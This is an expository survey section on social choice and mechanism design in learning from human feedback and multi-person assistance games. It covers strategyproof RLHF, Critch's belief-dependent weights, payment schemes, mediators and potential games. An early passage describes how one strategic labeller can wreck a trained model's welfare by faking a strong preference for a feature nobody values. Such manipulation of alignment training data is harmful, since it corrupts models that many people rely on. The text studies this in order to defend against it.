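### Learning from feedback that people may falsify

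In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare answers can influence a model that many others will use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes them as strategic once they understand how the system combines their comparisons. It cites Siththaranjan and others, who showed that standard methods implicitly use the Borda count, under which a voter can gain by misreporting.

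Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k labellers who each compare n pairs of answers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but she may answer as though her weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting her weights, whatever the others do. For one existing method, they show that a single strategic labeller can push average welfare almost to zero when nearly the highest possible level was achievable. She does this by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, such as length when the answers she likes happen to be long.

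Using the same voting theory as Fickinger and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what she wants. Suppose each of ten people values a different trip at 1, the others' favourites at 0, and a common trip at 0.99. A random dictator books her own favourite, for an average reward of 0.1, while the common trip would give everyone 0.99. If rewards are never negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, because each person has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite, which is worth at least as much to her as the best plan for the group.

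Weaker guarantees against misreporting allow more methods. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, in a model where each group cares solely about the probability of its favourite answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's weights separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. With d features, a labeller can gain at most an amount proportional to √(d/n) by misreporting. This bound requires the labeller's comparisons to cover all the policies the system might adopt, since a false report could lead to any of them.

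This method requires that the system can set each feature independently. If the features are length and politeness, the system must be able to give long rude answers as well as short polite ones. With exact estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If the median weight on length is positive, the system makes its answers as long as possible, so a labeller who wants long answers gains nothing by exaggerating her preference.

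A majority vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 60 labellers put a weight of 1 on length and 40 put a weight of −3 on it. The median is 1, so the method chooses long answers, but the average is −0.6, so short answers would give more welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy as labellers and data increase, but their proof relies on the median approaching the average, which happens if people's weights are spread symmetrically. In this example, adding labellers in the same proportions would leave the median at 1 and the average at −0.6.

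## Other assumptions that bring back a single planning problem

A fixed model of human behaviour leaves the assistant as the only decision-maker, but the model becomes inaccurate if people adapt to the assistant. Other assumptions bring back a single optimisation problem without limiting how strategic people can be. The assistant might already know what everyone wants, be able to move money between people, or be able to commit to a rule before anyone speaks. Some games are also structured so that individual gains follow one common function.

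### Known preferences and fixed weights

Suppose the assistant knows everybody's rewards and is the only one who acts. Nobody then has anything to signal or any rule to disobey. If the assistant gives person i the weight w_i, its objective is

Σ_i w_i J_i(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i R_i(s_t, a_t)]

The inner sum is a single reward, so this is an ordinary POMDP, or an MDP if the assistant sees the state. Critch and Russell (2017) show geometrically, in *Servant of Many Masters*, that every plan on the Pareto frontier solves this problem for some choice of weights. If the assistant may choose randomly between plans at the start, the achievable combinations of expected rewards form a convex shape with flat sides. Each point on its outer edge is the furthest the shape reaches in some direction, and the weights give that direction.

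If the assistant could see Ana's wish, it could give her a weight of w and Ben a weight of 1 − w. Y would be worth 2(1 − w), while X would be worth 4w if the wish is strong and w if it is weak. The assistant never chooses X when w is below 1/3, chooses it only for a strong wish when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always chooses it when w is above 2/3. These are the three deterministic plans on the frontier. At w = 1/3, the first two plans and every lottery between them are equally good, so the weights don't determine which to use. The choice matters to people who have agreed on a particular division of the benefits, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as an open problem.

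This approach requires the assistant to know people's preferences from the start, although it was meant to learn them by playing the assistance game. If it has to ask, Ana again has a reason to exaggerate, and Critch doesn't solve the problem of honest reporting either. Somebody must also supply the weights, because people's behaviour doesn't reveal them.

### Weights that shift when beliefs differ

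Fixed weights are enough only if people agree about how the world works. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are reversed. Neither cares about the colour.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
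|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| If red, all to Alice; if green, all to Bob | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the second plan, but a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives everything to Alice. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect at most 20.

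Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each person's reward using that person's own beliefs, and must change the weights as observations come in:

current weight of person i ∝ w_i × P_i(observations so far | actions so far)

where P_i is the probability person i would have given to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets it all. If she had thought red only 60% likely and Bob 40%, her weight would have risen to 0.6, and the robot would still have split the cake. That is what both would want, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

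Solving a single POMDP still gives the policy. The POMDP's hidden state includes an extra variable B, which is 1 with probability w_1 and 2 with probability w_2, and never changes. The POMDP uses Alice's model of the world and her reward if B is 1, and Bob's if B is 2. A policy's expected reward is therefore the weighted sum of the rewards Alice and Bob each expect from it. Updating the robot's belief about B by Bayes' rule reproduces the shifting weights. B corresponds to nothing in the world, and Critch calls it a fiction that ties what is true to what ought to be done.

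Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent for a small grid with two goals. One person wanted the first goal and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted the second goal and believed that a move fails with probability 0.2. When every move succeeded, the agent headed for the second goal but turned towards the first after eight moves. The first person had been certain of those eight successes, while the second would have given them a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first person's relative weight grew about sixfold. In another run, the first move failed. The first person had thought this impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero.

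The arrangement appeals to people before the observations arrive, but afterwards one side has lost. Desai and colleagues simulated the losing person's expectations at each step and found that they dropped sharply once the agent changed direction. They warn that this person may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell say such contracts are beneficial only if both sides uphold them after the bets are settled.

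The cake bet also may not be a good plan. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet gives one person the whole cake, for a total reward of 30, while splitting the cake yields 40. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they hold beliefs that can't both be right. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. An assistant that maximised the sum of rewards under any single belief would split the cake. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice suspected that Bob had already looked in the box, she should learn from his opinion instead of betting against it.

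### Payments that align each person with the group

If the assistant doesn't know what people want, it can try to use payments to give them a reason to be honest. Suppose that a euro is worth one unit of reward to everyone, and that Ana must pay Ben 2 euros whenever the assistant chooses X.

| Ana's wish | Choice | Ana, after payment | Ben, after payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | X | 2 | 2 | 4 |
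| strong | Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| weak | X | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| weak | Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ana's payoff now equals the sum minus 2 in every row. The best outcome for the group is therefore also the best for her, so she reports her wish honestly and welfare returns to its first-best value of 2.6. When pressing the button lowered her reward by 1.5, she also pressed honestly, but welfare was only 2.15 because nobody received the reward she lost.

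Any charge between 1 and 4 would separate a strong wish from a weak one. A charge of 2, equal to Ben's loss, also works for wishes of every other strength. With a charge of 1.5, Ana would take X if it were worth 1.8 to her, even though Ben would lose more than she gained.

This idea goes back to William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2007) applies it to decisions over many periods. Its team mechanism pays each person, in every period, the sum of everyone else's rewards. Each person's total is then J_1 + … + J_N, so the humans share a payoff again. The coordinator's best plan is an equilibrium, as it would be for a team. But someone has to fund the payments, which add up to N − 1 times total welfare.

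*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) avoids this expense by charging each person for the loss they cause the others. It uses the example of people queuing for a shared facility. Suppose three people share a household robot that can do one job a day. Their jobs are worth 10, 6 and 4 today, and each day of waiting takes away a tenth of what remains. The robot should do the most valuable job first. Without the first person, the other two would get 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. With her, they get 8.64, so she pays the difference of 0.96. She would pay 6 in an auction for a single job, but here she pays less because the others only have to wait. The second person pays 0.4 when his turn comes, and the third pays nothing.

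If the second person claimed that his job was worth 11, the robot would do it first, and he would pay 1.36 for delaying the others. That would leave him with 4.64 instead of the 5.04 he gets by being honest. The lie would reduce the group's total by the same 0.4.

### Where the money goes

Bergemann and Välimäki's charges leave the planner with a surplus. In Ana and Ben's game, they would also make Ben pay 1 when Ana's wish is weak, because without him the assistant would have chosen X for her. The planner would then collect 1.3 on average. If that money left the group, Ana and Ben would keep only 1.3 of their 2.6, less than the 2 they would have if the assistant ignored Ana.

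Returning the money can undo the incentives. Ana can safely pay Ben because everybody knows what Y is worth to him. Suppose instead that only Ben knows this value, which is 0.5 or 3.5 with equal probability, and that Ana pays him whatever he says he loses from X. If the value is really 0.5, claiming 3.5 earns him 0.9 more on average and never hurts him. If Ana's wish is strong, she pays him 3.5 instead of 0.5. If it is weak, he gets Y instead of X plus a payment, and either is worth 0.5 to him.

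Economists solved this for one-off decisions in the 1970s by charging each person the average loss that their report causes the others. The average is calculated from the prior, so the people who receive the payment can't influence it. But over several periods, people learn about one another before they report. Athey and Segal illustrate this problem with an example in which a seller can supply a quantity x at a cost of x²/(2k), and only he knows his capacity k. A buyer trades with him twice, and just before the second trade she learns v, the value of each unit to her. The best quantity for the second trade is kv, and the first trade has already revealed k to her by the time she reports v.

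Suppose k averages 0.5 but turns out to be 0.8, and v is 0.5. If the buyer pays what her report would cost an average seller, she does best to report v as 0.8. This raises the quantity from 0.4 to 0.64 and lowers the joint gain from the second trade from 0.1 to 0.064. If she instead paid this seller's actual cost, she would report v honestly, but the seller would overstate k to collect more.

Athey and Segal charge the buyer k(v² − E[v²])/2, the amount by which her report changes the seller's expected cost. For a given k, this charge rises with v exactly as the seller's cost does, so she reports honestly. When she does, the charge averages zero whatever k the seller has reported, so he gains nothing by manipulating the charge. The same construction balances the budget whenever each person's reward depends only on their own information and one person's information doesn't predict another's.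 An assistance game with independent types meets both conditions.

Making everyone willing to take part is harder. Bergemann and Välimäki's scheme never gives anyone a reason to leave, but it doesn't balance the budget. Athey and Segal can combine a balanced budget with voluntary participation if the players are patient enough and their private information doesn't persist too long. In an assistance game a person's type never changes, so their guarantee doesn't apply. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* claims that both schemes may have only inefficient equilibria once players discard weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

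All these schemes also require money to be worth the same to everyone. Let m be the reward that Ana gives up with each euro. She is willing to pay 2 euros for X if 2m is less than what X is worth to her, so the charge works only if m is between 0.5 and 2. If she is poor and m is 3, even a strong wish isn't worth the charge, and the assistant always chooses Y. If she is rich and m is 0.25, she buys X even when she hardly wants it. The assistant could adjust the charge to her circumstances if it knew m, but that again requires an exchange rate between people.

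### A mediator who hears reports and recommends actions

A designer who can't use money may still be able to use a mediator, which receives a private report from each person and then privately recommends an action to each. The result is a communication equilibrium if nobody can gain by lying to the mediator, disobeying it, or both. The mediator resembles the coordinator, except that it has to ask people for their types and they are free to ignore its advice.

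Suppose everyone acts once and the assistant carries out the mediator's decision. Let μ(a | θ) be the probability that the mediator recommends the actions a after the reports θ. For every human i with type θ_i, every false report θ_i′ and every rule d for replacing a recommended action with another, we need

Σ_θ₋ᵢ P₀(θ₋ᵢ | θ_i) Σ_a [μ(a | θ_i, θ₋ᵢ) R_i(a; θ_i) − μ(a | θ_i′, θ₋ᵢ) R_i(d(a_i), a₋ᵢ; θ_i)] ≥ 0

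where the subscript −i stands for everybody except i. The first term is what she expects from honesty and obedience, and the second is what she expects from the deviation. The rewards and P₀ are known numbers, so each condition is linear in the unknown probabilities μ, as is expected welfare. The best plan therefore solves a linear program. Considering only plans in which people are honest and obedient loses nothing, because a mediator can carry out whatever lies and disobedience people had been planning on their behalf.

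*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) extends this to games with many steps. An equilibrium requires only that no single player can gain by deviating while the others comply, so the mediator's plan has to cover only one liar at a time instead of every combination of lies, which would require an enormous plan. This keeps the linear program at most roughly quadratic in the size of the game tree, and it can maximise welfare or any other objective.

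By contrast, finding a good Nash or cheap-talk equilibrium is NP-hard, as is finding the best correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions without passing information between players. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to their mediator's memory of what everyone has reported. The game tree can still be huge. With three humans, each with four actions and five types, and an assistant with two actions, five rounds produce about 4 × 10¹² possible histories.

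A mediator can't help when Ana's messages are free, because she still wants X whatever her type is. The best the mediator can do is always choose Y.

But a mediator does help when a press lowers Ana's reward by 0.5. Without one, welfare is 2 if nobody presses and 1.55 in the informative equilibrium. Suppose the assistant acts as its own mediator and promises to choose X after half of all presses and Y otherwise. With a weak wish, Ana gains nothing on average by pressing, so she presumably doesn't. With a strong wish, she presses and gets 1.5 on average. Welfare is then 0.3 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5) + 0.7 × 2 = 2.15, and no other promise does better.

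The promise has to be binding. Once Ana has pressed, the assistant knows that her wish is strong and that X would produce 4 instead of 2, so its best choice would be to grant every request. If she expected that, she would also press when her wish was weak. In Zhang and Sandholm's model, the mediator fixes its strategy before anyone moves, whereas the assistant in a multi-principal assistance game chooses what is best at each point. A developer could program the rule in advance, but people would have to believe that no later update would replace it.

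Commitment also changes the kind of planning problem. Because of the honesty conditions, the assistant can't choose the best action for each belief separately. What it does after a strong Ana presses determines whether a weak Ana would imitate her.

The result is also a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily a perfect Bayesian one, so it may rely on recommendations that people would refuse to follow if the relevant situation arose.

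Ana's difficulty would disappear if she could prove that her wish was strong. The assistant could choose X only when it saw proof, and welfare would be 2.6. Zhang and Sandholm use the term "full certification" for the general case, in which people may stay silent but cannot lie. The linear program for this case grows almost linearly with the size of the tree. People can sometimes certify facts such as a medical appointment, but it is hard to see how they could certify the strength of a wish.

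### When individual gains follow a common function

Some games need neither money nor a mediator. A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ of everyone's policies such that, whenever one player i switches from π_i to π_i′ and the others stay put,

J_i(π_i′, π₋ᵢ) − J_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(π_i′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π_i, π₋ᵢ)

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named these "potential games" in 1996. The players can have different payoffs, as long as a single function changes by exactly the amount any player gains or loses by switching alone. For the two friends choosing between the opera and the football match, let Φ be 2 if they go out together, 1 if each goes alone to his own favourite, and 0 if each goes alone to the other's favourite. If each is alone at his own favourite and the friend at the opera joins the other at the football, he gains 1, and Φ rises from 1 to 2. The change in Φ also equals the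 change in the switching friend's payoff for the other three possible switches.

A list of policies that maximises Φ is an equilibrium, like a team's best joint policy, because any player who gained by switching alone would raise Φ. In a finite game, players who take turns improving their own payoffs must eventually stop, because each improvement raises Φ. Cleo and Dan's improvements cycle forever, so their game can't be a potential game. If Φ can be written as an expected sum of discounted rewards, the coordinator can use it as the common payoff and solve the resulting POMDP, and the players will have a reason to follow the plan.

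The plan need not be good for them, however. Suppose ten drivers choose between the two roads in Garrido-Merchán's traffic example. One road costs each driver 1, and the other costs k/10 if k drivers use it. The potential is minus the following quantity:

(10 − k) + (1/10 + 2/10 + … + k/10)

A driver who joins k others on the second road changes his own cost by (k + 1)/10 − 1, and the potential changes by the same amount. The potential is smallest when nine or ten drivers take the second road, which gives a total cost of 9.1 or 10, compared with 7.5 for the planner's even split. The potential includes each new driver's own cost but leaves out the delay he causes to those already on the road.

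Few assistance games with several humans are potential games. The assistant's payoff is the sum of the humans' rewards, so Φ can differ from that sum only by a term that doesn't depend on the assistant's policy. For each human i, Φ can differ from her own reward only by a term that doesn't depend on her policy. Subtracting one condition from the other shows that the other humans' total reward must be the sum of a term that doesn't depend on the assistant's policy and a term that doesn't depend on human i's policy. Human i's policy therefore must not change how the assistant's policy affects that total.

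Ana's free button violates this condition. Ben doesn't mind whether the assistant ignores presses or answers them with X if Ana never presses the button, but the difference is worth 2 to him if she always does. The condition fails whenever one person's signal can change how the assistant treats another person, which is the usual reason for listening to signals. In games with several steps, finding a potential for each step isn't enough, because an action also affects the next state, and the players may disagree about that state's value.

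Payments can create a potential where none exists, or replace an existing one with a better one. When Ana pays Ben 2 for X, her payoff is the sum of rewards minus a constant, so the sum is a potential. Tolls can have the same effect on the roads. Each of the k drivers on the second road pays a toll of (k − 1)/10, which equals the delay he causes the others. With five drivers there, each bears a total of 0.9 and has no reason to leave. A sixth would bear 1.1, so he stays on the first road. The drivers now split evenly, as the planner wanted, provided that no driver's share of the toll money depends on the road he takes.
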